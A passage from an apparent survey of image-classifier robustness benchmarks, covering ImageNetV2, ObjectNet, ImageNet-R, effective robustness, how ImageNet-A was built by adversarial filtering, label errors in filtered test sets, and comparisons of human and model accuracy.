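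When Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues grouped pictures by their number of labels, the typical model still scored lower on ImageNetV2 in most groups by the more demanding measure. This result doesn't support their conclusion that models do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 on average. Workers may well be less likely to select cluttered pictures, so the estimated effects of clutter and low selection frequency may overlap and can't simply be added together.

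### ObjectNet: household objects in odd positions

People who post photographs online tend to show objects from their usual side and in their usual place. To avoid this bias, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, asked online workers to take new pictures of objects in their own homes. The room, viewpoint and rotation were chosen at random from four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations. A phone app overlaid a box on the camera image to show how to turn the object. The workers never saw an example of the object, so that they wouldn't look for one like it.

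The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 for ObjectNet. Nearly a quarter of the submissions were photographs of screens, taken by workers who did not own the object. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the pictures to train any model. Each picture has a one-pixel red border, which makes copies easy to spot in other collections.

Barbu and colleagues tested six leading networks, dating from 2012 to 2018, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures than on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29% right on ObjectNet. It recognised more than 60% of the plungers and drills, but under 5% of the plates and pitchers. Newer networks did better on both test sets, but the gap stayed about the same.

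Barbu and colleagues examined how much of the gap comes from the three factors they controlled, which were room, rotation and viewpoint. They ranked the rooms, rotations and viewpoints from best to worst within each class, then averaged over the classes. Accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst viewpoints. With only the better conditions, accuracy nearly returned to its ImageNet level.

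These figures probably overstate the effects. ObjectNet has about 160 pictures per class, or roughly 40 per room. With so few pictures, accuracy in the best and worst of four rooms would differ by about 10 to 15 points even if the room made no difference. Choosing the better conditions after seeing the results overstates their effect for the same reason.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that ObjectNet's pictures differ from ImageNet's in more than superficial ways. Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the pictures. Training on eight pictures per class raised accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 per class raised it only to 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by an average of about 37 points.

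ObjectNet covers only household objects that are easy to move, so it has no animals, cars or buildings. Taori and colleagues mention a critic who found problems with some of its labels, but a large drop in accuracy remained after allowing for those problems.

### Sketches, toys and tattoos

ImageNet's makers told their workers to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Two later test sets consist of the kinds of images the workers had to reject.

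*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has the same 1,000 classes as the ImageNet validation set and is about the same size. Sketches keep an object's shape but lose its colour, its texture and usually its background, so the dataset tests whether a classifier can recognise objects without those cues.

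The test set accompanied a training method meant to make networks rely less on colour and texture. Small extra classifiers use the network's early layers to predict the object from one patch of the picture at a time. The network learns to make these classifiers fail while still classifying the whole picture correctly, which forces it to combine information from different places. The method helped on an older, smaller collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. An AlexNet trained on the other three styles recognised 54% of the sketches, and the best version of the method raised this to 64.1%.

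ImageNet-R, where R stands for renditions, covers many more styles. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues built it by searching Flickr for ImageNet's classes together with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Online workers discarded the wrong results, and graduate students then checked the rest. The set has only 200 classes, because some objects, such as radiators, rarely appear in art, and others, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, are hard to tell apart reliably in cartoons. It also contains most of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures for its classes, so results on the two sets are not independent.

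The next table gives some of the first results, from 2020. The photographs are ImageNet validation images of the same 200 classes.

| Network and training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| Pretrained on the full ImageNet | 93.0 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| Trained on adversarial examples | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | 51.8 |
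| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2 | 41.3 | 51.9 |

Training on about ten times as many labelled photographs, with almost no drawings among them, raised accuracy on the renditions by only a point. Augmentation that changes textures raised it by up to 11 points. The network trained on adversarial examples had the smallest gap in the table but was also the worst at recognising renditions, so a small gap is not enough to call a model robust.

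### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Taori and colleagues designed two measures to deal with this problem. They begin with two imaginary models. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly better on the shifted test, but only because it started much higher. It lost 14 points and the first model lost 5, so Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

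To compare models with different standard accuracies, we need to know what accuracy to expect from each under the shift. Taori and colleagues derived this by running 204 trained networks through 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The conditions included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, video frames, 38 corruptions and several adversarial attacks. For each natural shift, they plotted every network's accuracy on the shifted test against its standard accuracy, both on the logit scale. Where a test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they computed standard accuracy on those classes alone.

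The 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training lay close to a straight line. The r², or share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for, rounded to 1.00 for ImageNetV2. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet and for one set of video frames, and 0.83 for another set of frames, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. The networks ranged from AlexNet to designs seven years newer, so new architectures had made models more accurate without making them more robust than their accuracy predicted. The points for ImageNet-A instead form a bent line because of how its makers selected the pictures.

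The line provides the expected accuracy. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of a model f on the standard test and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted test. Let β(x) be the accuracy that the line predicts on the shifted test for a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, even if it loses much of its accuracy. For the imaginary pair, we can use Recht and colleagues' formula for ImageNetV2 as β. It predicts 68.6% for the model with 80% standard accuracy and 79.7% for the one with 90%, so their effective robustness is 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points and 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points.

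Effective robustness can also rise because a method has made a model worse at the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure. If f′ is the model f after some treatment meant to make it robust, its relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Relative robustness is the change a treatment makes to a model's accuracy on the shifted test. A useful treatment should score above zero on both relative and effective robustness, but adversarial training often does not. One test in the study counts a model as correct on a video frame only if it is also correct on all the neighbouring frames. On this test, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning their answers were more stable than their accuracy predicted. But the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models among them was −8.5 points, meaning an untreated network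 got more frames right.

### Do robustness methods lift models above the line?

On the new photographs in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, nearly all the methods in the study left networks on or near the line. The main exceptions were some networks trained on far more data, and even they gained little.

Effective robustness to corrupted images was also a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues compared the two across the networks with special training or extra data and found a correlation of 0.24, which means that one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between effective robustness to adversarial attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

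Such a relation is hard to detect on ImageNetV2, though, because the networks lie so close to its line that there is little effective robustness to predict, and small measurement errors can hide a weak connection. Taori and colleagues repeated the comparison with their other natural shifts and reached similar conclusions. Accuracy on a few corruptions, such as changed brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked accuracy on new photographs better than the average across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions still didn't raise networks much above the line.

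Results differ on the renditions in ImageNet-R, where the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network with a modified design reached 22.7 points, and its accuracy on the renditions was 5.7 points higher than its untreated counterpart's. Some networks trained on extra data did even better, reaching up to 29.1 points, but others gained much less.

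Hendrycks and colleagues take ImageNet-R as clear evidence against the view that robustness methods can't help with natural shifts. Both groups can be right, because there are different kinds of shift. Augmentation mostly alters textures and fine detail, which also change between a photograph and a cartoon. It helps much less when the objects themselves are different. To show this, Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 kinds of business from Google StreetView photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. They then tested the networks in France, where the buildings look different. Error rates roughly doubled, and none of the augmentation methods helped much.

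### Where the line holds and where it breaks

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked well beyond ImageNet for straight-line relationships between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from modern networks to decades-old methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training images. They plotted accuracy on the probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range much as the logit scale does.

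| Training images | Shifted test | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | a repeat of its collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same pictures with fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same pictures, brightened | 0.940 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | new cameras | 0.881 |
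| Camera-trap photographs, without pretraining | new cameras | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, the old methods fell on the same line as the networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. This is surprising because existing theory only limits how much a model's accuracy can differ between two similar sets of images. Within that limit, models with equal standard accuracy could differ widely on the shifted test.

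Miller and colleagues include the camera traps among their successes, but for models without pretraining, the line leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. Pretrained models followed a separate line on the camera traps. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, however, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as the rest.

In some cases, accuracy on familiar data hardly predicted accuracy on new data. The clearest example is a medical task in which a model decides whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't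 make the relation more consistent, while strong augmentation reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

The line also broke down for the camera traps when Miller and colleagues split the familiar images into training and test sets in another way, and for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, although it held for many other corruptions of the CIFAR-10 pictures. A close fit on ImageNetV2 therefore does not guarantee a close fit on a different shift. In a task like the tumour detection, the model with the best standard accuracy could fail at a new hospital.

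### What if the models learned from different images?

Effective robustness uses the ImageNet validation set to measure a model's accuracy on familiar kinds of images. That is reasonable for networks trained on ImageNet, but a model trained on captioned pictures from the web may not have been trained on ImageNet's images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, the Flickr collection of 100 million pictures. The conclusion about which models were more robust reversed when standard accuracy was measured on YFCC images instead of ImageNet.

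Invented numbers show how this can happen. Model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 76% on ImageNet, 40% on a YFCC test and 36% on drawings. Model B, trained on YFCC, scores 40% on ImageNet, 60% on the YFCC test and 30% on drawings. If ImageNet-trained models that score 40% on ImageNet usually score 12% on drawings, model B does 18 points better on drawings than expected from its ImageNet score. If YFCC-trained models that score 40% on the YFCC test usually score 15% on drawings, model A does 21 points better than expected from its YFCC score. Each model appears robust when the standard test comes from the other model's training source, because that test understates what the model has learned.

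The 2023 study proposes predicting a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on both standard tests, ImageNet and YFCC images. A model counts as robust only if it exceeds that prediction. The method needs test images that match each model's training set, which outsiders can't easily assemble when a company keeps its training images private. Without them, a web-trained model that scores far above the ImageNet line may be robust, or it may only look robust because ImageNet is an unfamiliar test for it.

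## How was ImageNet-A filtered, and are its images hard or mislabelled?

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. They were selected by adversarial filtering, which builds a test set by keeping only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. A model's answer can differ from a photograph's label because the photograph is hard to classify or because the label is wrong, and the filter keeps the photograph in either case.

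### The filtering procedure

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, like taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a forgivable one, like taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out classes that are vague ("spiral"), often form the background ("valley"), have changed since 2012 ("iPod") or overlap with others ("honeycomb" and "bee house").

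They then downloaded pictures of these classes from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify photos of wildlife. They took provisional labels from users' labels and tags.

Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten different crops of every picture. One was an ordinary ImageNet network that could choose only among the 200 classes, and the other had extra training on those classes. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted a picture if either network got even one crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

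Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others. To keep the mistakes varied, a second filter kept at most 15 images of each confusion. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the class list spent several months picking out clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. The number of dragonfly images fell as follows.

| Step | Dragonfly pictures left |
|---|---|
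| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Removal of pictures the networks could classify | 8,925 |
| Limit on repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Selection by hand | 80 |

The networks removed 89% of the pictures, and the students then kept about one in 18 of the shortlisted pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues note that hundreds more would have qualified if there had been time to select them.

### Early scores and typical mistakes

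The networks used for filtering score about zero by design, so only the scores of other networks are informative. Random guessing among the 200 classes gives 0.5% accuracy, while most classifiers reach at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes. The networks in the next table were all trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
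|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 (larger version) | 10.2 |
| Res2Net-152, a redesigned ResNet | 22.4 |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2 |

Better network designs and training methods raised accuracy from 2% to 28% without any new photographs, while pretraining a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet, which is roughly ten times larger, raised it only to 11.4%. Data augmentation helped ResNet-50 less than pretraining did. AugMix, which had helped a good deal on ImageNet-C, reached 3.8%, and the best method, which pastes part of one training image into another, reached 7.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on four fifths of ImageNet-A itself, and it classified less than 2% of the remaining fifth correctly. The images don't seem to share one simple cue that a network could learn from 6,000 examples.

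After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of mistake. Networks apply a visual pattern too broadly, for example by labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. They rely on colour and texture. They also name an object that usually accompanies what is in the picture, such as a hummingbird when there is only a feeder, or a shovel when there is snow. The network labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These observations don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

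Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. This estimate favours people, because the students had memorised the class list and unclear pictures had already been removed by hand. The procedure selects pictures that are hard for one network and easy for people, which guarantees a large gap between human accuracy and that network's accuracy.

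### Small objects and distracting backgrounds

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, examined why ImageNet-A's pictures are hard. They noticed that the object often fills only a small part of the picture and that the background is cluttered or unusual, such as a stingray lying on a beach. For 100 random pictures, they mapped which areas had most influenced a ResNeXt-50's answer. In about 70% of the mistakes, those areas did not overlap with the object.

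Ten volunteers then cropped the pictures to the labelled object, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.2%. This figure exaggerates the effect of cropping, because ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50 had misclassified, and almost any change to them would lead it to classify some correctly. But the accuracy of five networks not used in the filtering also rose by between 11 and 29 percentage points.

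Cropping both removes the background and enlarges the object. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on crops in which the object stayed about as large as before. It got 16.9% right, so removing the background seems to account for about two thirds of the gain. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that enlarging every ImageNet-A picture and keeping only its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, because the object tends to be in the middle. Part of any improvement on ImageNet-A may therefore come from finding the object rather than from recognising unusual forms of it.

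Background is also only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues collected 3,286 cropped pictures that ResNet-50 still got wrong, and the best network they tested got 49.6% of them right. Two people who had practised on the 200 classes got 79.5% and 76.7% right on a sample of 600. Both were wrong on 47 of the sampled pictures, so a small share is hard for people too or has a doubtful label.

### Why the curve bends

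On most test sets of new photographs, accuracy rises steadily with standard accuracy, but Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in this relationship on ImageNet-A. Networks with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance. Above that level, each additional point of standard accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, compared with about 1.1 on ImageNetV2.

The filter alone can produce such a bend. Suppose ResNet-50 classifies 890 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and a new test consists of the 110 it missed. A better network gets the same 890 right and ten more. Its accuracy on all 1,000 photographs is one point higher than ResNet-50's, but on the new test it scores 10 out of 110, or 9%, while ResNet-50 scores zero. A weaker network gets 850 right, nearly all of them among the same 890, so it also scores close to zero on the new test. In practice, better networks miss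 some photographs that ResNet-50 gets right, and ImageNet-A's pictures come from a different source than ImageNet's, but the same arithmetic applies.

Another reason for the steep rise is that good networks already have a standard accuracy above 90% on the 200 classes. For a network at 92%, gaining one more point means making an eighth fewer mistakes.

A near-zero score on ImageNet-A therefore means that the network resembles the one used to select the images, not that the images are almost impossible to classify. Taesiri and colleagues measured 1.75% for AlexNet and 0.21% for ResNet-50, although AlexNet's standard accuracy is about 20 points lower. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder distribution shift, and they point to a similar case in language research. When Swag, a filtered test of common sense, was released, the best model scored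 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

### Wrong labels in ImageNet itself

Researchers have since had people relabel ImageNet's whole validation set at least twice. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) introduced one set of new labels, called ReaL, and used it to rescore recent classifiers. Their gains over older classifiers were much smaller than on the original labels, which suggests that some of the progress came from learning the quirks of the original labelling.

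For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators, who drew a box around every object that stands out, with suggestions from several models. The team found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. A third of the pictures show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled as the Saharan horned viper, shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. The team identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

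Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two relabelings and found that for 14% of the pictures, they differ on whether the original label is wrong. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to Volkov and colleagues' annotations and 15.7% according to ReaL, but only about 6% are wrong according to both.

### Filtering by failure collects wrong labels

Guo used the relabelled pictures to measure how many wrong labels get through a filter that keeps only pictures classifiers get wrong. The study tested 66 classifiers, trained with ImageNet labels, on the validation set. Of the 1,892 pictures that all 66 got wrong, 61% had a wrong label (69% according to ReaL), compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

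A simple formula relates the two shares. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all pictures that pass the filter, and c the share of mislabelled pictures that pass it. The share of wrong labels among the pictures that pass is then

θ = πc / f

Among the pictures on which the annotators reached a verdict, 11.1% were mislabelled before filtering, and 3.75% passed the filter. Of those that passed, 61% were mislabelled. This implies that about 20.6% of mislabelled pictures passed, compared with only 1.6% of correctly labelled ones. A classifier that correctly names the object in a mislabelled picture disagrees with the label, so it doesn't remove the picture. A correctly labelled picture is removed if any one of the 66 classifiers recognises the object. Adding classifiers therefore removes hard, correctly labelled pictures faster than mislabelled ones. Each time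 a stricter filter halved the number of remaining pictures, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

Another 26% of the 1,892 pictures have a correct label but show objects from several classes. Only 11% are what a hard test needs, pictures with a correct label and a single labelled class that every classifier still got wrong. Ranking pictures by how little confidence the classifiers have in the label, a standard way to search for label errors, finds 58% wrong labels, almost as high a share as among the 1,892. The pattern also holds outside the validation set. All 66 classifiers failed on 726 ImageNetV2 pictures, and according to an independent relabelling by people, 67% of those have wrong labels.

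Some correctly labelled pictures are hard for classifiers. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers got 5,735 validation pictures wrong, and both relabelings agree that 444 of these show only the class on their label. Guo tested 36 other models, which averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 pictures and 44% on the 444, compared with 79% on the full validation set. The 444 are therefore much harder than usual, but wrong and ambiguous labels made the larger group look harder than it was.

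### How reliable are ImageNet-A's labels?

Nobody has relabelled all of ImageNet-A, but Guo had one volunteer check the labels of 200 of its images without seeing any model's predictions. The volunteer marked 60 as unclear and judged 14 of the other 140 labels wrong (10%, with a 95% interval of 5 to 16%). This rate is no higher than in ImageNet as a whole, and Guo concludes that ImageNet-A has no measurable excess of wrong labels. The next table compares this rate with Guo's other measurements.

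| Pictures | Wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 11 |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 28 |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 61 |
| Validation pictures of ImageNet-A's 200 classes | 6.5 |
| Those that pass most of ImageNet-A's automatic filter | 24 |
| ImageNet-A (one volunteer) | 10 |
| ImageNet-Hard, pictures from ImageNet | 32 |
| ImageNet-Hard, pictures from elsewhere (one volunteer) | 41 |

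The fairest comparison for ImageNet-A is with the 6.5% for the same 200 classes, but the evidence for a difference is less clear there. The volunteer missed 4 of 14 labels known to be wrong in a set of control pictures. Correcting for this raises the estimated share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A to 14%, with an interval of 7 to 25%, whose lower end is just above 6.5%. The share would be 7% if all the unclear pictures had correct labels and 37% if they all had wrong ones. ImageNet-A may well have a slightly higher share of wrong labels than 6.5%, but these results rule out a share near 61%.

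Other estimates don't settle how many pictures are mislabelled. Volkov and colleagues took the ImageNet-A pictures on which two models that tend to make different mistakes gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the label for 14.8% of these pictures, compared with 2.6% for ImageNet pictures of the same classes with corrected labels. If wrong labels explain the difference, at least 433 pictures, or 5.8% of ImageNet-A, are mislabelled. This assumes that the two models agree on a wrong answer no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary pictures, which is doubtful because Hendrycks and colleagues chose pictures that networks misclassified. Li and colleagues' volunteers discarded only 127 pictures, or 1.7%, including an "ambulance" picture without an ambulance and a "cucumber" picture that shows eyeshades. But their task was to crop objects, and they knew the labels in advance, so they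 may have accepted labels that a closer check would reject.

Manual selection is probably the main reason ImageNet-A has fewer wrong labels than its automatic filter alone would produce. Guo applied part of that filter to the validation pictures of the 200 classes, using one of the two networks and no manual selection. Of the 223 pictures that passed, 24% had a wrong label, almost four times the 6.5% before filtering. The students who made ImageNet-A could reject any doubtful picture because they needed only a few from each shortlist. A test in which models answer questions about pictures supports this explanation. Its makers kept questions that had fooled models but removed those that people judged invalid, and disputed answers were rarer in it (10.5%) than in a standard set (19.2%).

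Leaving vague and overlapping classes out of the class list lowered the share of wrong labels before any filtering from 11.1% to 6.5%. The shorter list also reduced the number of pictures that passed the filter. With all 1,000 classes available, 6.9% of the pictures passed, and 28% of those had a wrong label. With only 200, a network can no longer confuse the object with something from the other 800 classes, so it gets more pictures right and only 2.3% pass. The restriction removes correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures at similar rates, so the share of wrong labels barely changes. The filter therefore looks very strict but collects fewer label errors than an equally strict filter over all 1,000 classes would. Guo's general trend predicted 60% wrong labels from the number of pictures that passed, but the actual share was 24%.

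The correctly labelled pictures that passed the filter also fit Li and colleagues' explanation. The object in them typically covered 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all validation pictures of these classes.

### ImageNet-Hard: a stricter filter with more label errors

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from images that a large CLIP model misclassified in all 324 crops they tried (36 sizes at nine positions each). The candidates came from ImageNet's validation set and from six test sets derived from it, including ImageNet-A.

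The filter left 13,925 pictures. Taesiri and colleagues removed 295 that were clearly unusable, such as an all-black picture labelled "great white shark". One of the researchers then flagged 3,133 pictures with doubtful labels, and the team removed 2,280 of these after 41 students checked them. The team also removed 370 pictures from classes that people can hardly tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which left 10,980. They estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

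Guo's figure for the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet is more than twice as high. Of the 5,464 pictures Guo could match to relabelled originals, 32% have no correct label among the answers ImageNet-Hard accepts. The cleaning was much less strict than ImageNet-A's. Taesiri and colleagues rejected pictures that looked wrong and kept 79% of those left after filtering, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues picked out the clear ones and kept 5.5% of the dragonfly shortlist. ImageNet-Hard also uses all 1,000 classes, including those easiest to confuse.

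The two filtered tests rank CLIP and ResNet-50 in opposite order, although the models have almost the same standard accuracy, about 75%. CLIP scored 71.3% on ImageNet-A and 1.9% on ImageNet-Hard, while ResNet-50 scored 0.2% and 14.7%. Each model scored low on the test it was used to filter. Models similar to the filter also tend to score low. None of 68 other CLIP-type models reached 16% on ImageNet-Hard, while a network trained on ImageNet and using a much higher image resolution reached 39%. A comparison between web-trained and ImageNet-trained models therefore depends partly on which kind of model filtered the test. ImageNet-A was filtered with a model trained on ImageNet, so it probably overstates the advantage of web-scale data, though CLIP's 71% is too high for the filter alone to explain.

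### How wrong labels change scores

A model that always names the object correctly is still marked wrong when the label is wrong. If 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, such a model can score at most 90%, or between 84% and 95% given the uncertainty in that estimate. The estimated human accuracy of 90% may also reflect wrong labels as much as human mistakes. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the model's limit would be 68%.

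Models can exceed such a limit by reproducing the wrong labels. The best of the 103 models Guo tested scored 91.5% on a sample of ImageNet-A. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best model gave the official label for half of the 697 pictures in which the annotators had found no ImageNet class. The model may have learned the original labellers' habits from ImageNet's training set, or the annotators may have missed a class that was present.

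For this reason, correcting the labels can leave a model's score almost unchanged. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best model scored 62.5% with the original answers and 70.5% when Guo also accepted the classes that annotators had found. But the higher score still counts matches to wrong original labels as correct. When Guo accepted only classes that are in the picture, and left out pictures without any, the model scored 64.3% before the correction and 65.3% after. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same, with none of the top ten moving more than two places.

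Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of some models more than others. With Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels, the validation accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a specialised classifier, rose by less than 0.1 points. Models trained on ImageNet's labels have probably learned some of the errors in them. Standard accuracy therefore understates what models without that training can recognise, which also affects any robustness measure calculated from it.

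Guo shows how much label errors can affect effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what standard accuracy predicts. For 22 zero-shot models, average effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard was −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 with corrected ones. The change from negative to positive is weak evidence, because AI models supplied the corrections for half of the test. On the half that people relabelled, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4. It may have stayed negative because CLIP, itself a zero-shot model, was used to choose the images.

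### Later tests built from model failures

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) made the pictures in *ImageNet-D* with an image generator, Stable Diffusion, instead of searching for them. They combined the 113 classes shared by ImageNet and ObjectNet with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, in prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". CLIP recognised about 94% of the results, so unusual combinations alone didn't make the pictures hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only pictures that three CLIP models and a ResNet-50 all got wrong, and 4,835 remained after people checked them.

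Other models also had low accuracy on ImageNet-D. ResNet-101 fell from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6%, and a CLIP model that wasn't used in the filter fell from 68.0% to 21.9%. But generated pictures add a new source of label error, because the label is the word given to the generator, which may draw something else. The checking standard was also loose, since people could accept a picture if its object could serve the same purpose as the labelled one. When Guo applied the same four-model rule to ImageNet's validation pictures, 41% of those that passed had a wrong label. The share in ImageNet-D may be quite different, because its pictures are new and people checked them afterwards.

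Failure filters have also shaped tests for models that take both images and text. ZeroBench (2025), for example, is a visual test that all leading models failed when it appeared. Guo reports that NaturalBench (2024) discarded about 40% of its candidate pairs of pictures because one caption could describe both. Guo recommends that builders of such tests run their filter on a relabelled image set and report how many of the labels that pass are wrong.

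## How do people and machines compare on the same images?

In a 2020 test, trained people scored about the same on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while all the classifiers tested alongside them lost accuracy on ImageNetV2. By 2021, the best models had caught up with people on distorted pictures, at least when people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. By 2025, the best models also matched or beat people on distortions that are rare on the web. But people and models still tend to fail on different pictures.

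### The first human scores

The human error rate of about 5% that ResNet beat in 2015 comes from one of two people whom the organisers of the ImageNet competition tested. Both people saw test pictures next to a list of the 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures per class, and could choose up to five classes for each picture. The organisers compared the results with those of GoogLeNet, the network that won the competition in 2014.

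| Person | Practice pictures | Test pictures | Person's top-5 error (%) | GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Second | 100 | 258 | 12.0 | 5.8 |

The second person had practised less and made mistakes more than twice as often. Nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking that the correct class was on the list. About 37% of the first person's mistakes involved similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not thinking of the right class. So ResNet beat one person at a task in which most human mistakes came from not knowing the classes well enough.

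The organisers attributed 21% of GoogLeNet's mistakes to small or thin objects, 13% to photographs with colour filters and 6% to drawings, toys, statues and the like. They attributed none of the first person's mistakes to these causes. The weaknesses that later robustness tests measured were therefore already visible in ImageNet's own pictures.

### Five trained labellers on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

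In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues gave five labellers much more training during a year-long experiment. Three of the five first checked 182,597 answers that 72 models had given for 40,683 pictures from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, marking each answer right or wrong. A picture could therefore have several correct answers.

Pictures with several valid labels explain only part of why models do worse on ImageNetV2. Anzaku and colleagues attributed much of the drop to these pictures, but they compared two sets of labels made by different procedures. Shankar and colleagues used the same procedure for both test sets, and models still lost about 5 to 8 points.

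After a six-month break, all five labellers practised on other ImageNet pictures. They wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart, and a dog-show judge helped with the hardest breeds. Each then labelled 1,000 pictures from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2 in random order. They could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per class. They took a median of 26 seconds per picture.

| Labeller or model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet, objects only (%) | ImageNetV2, objects only (%) |
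|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| EfficientNet-B8 | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
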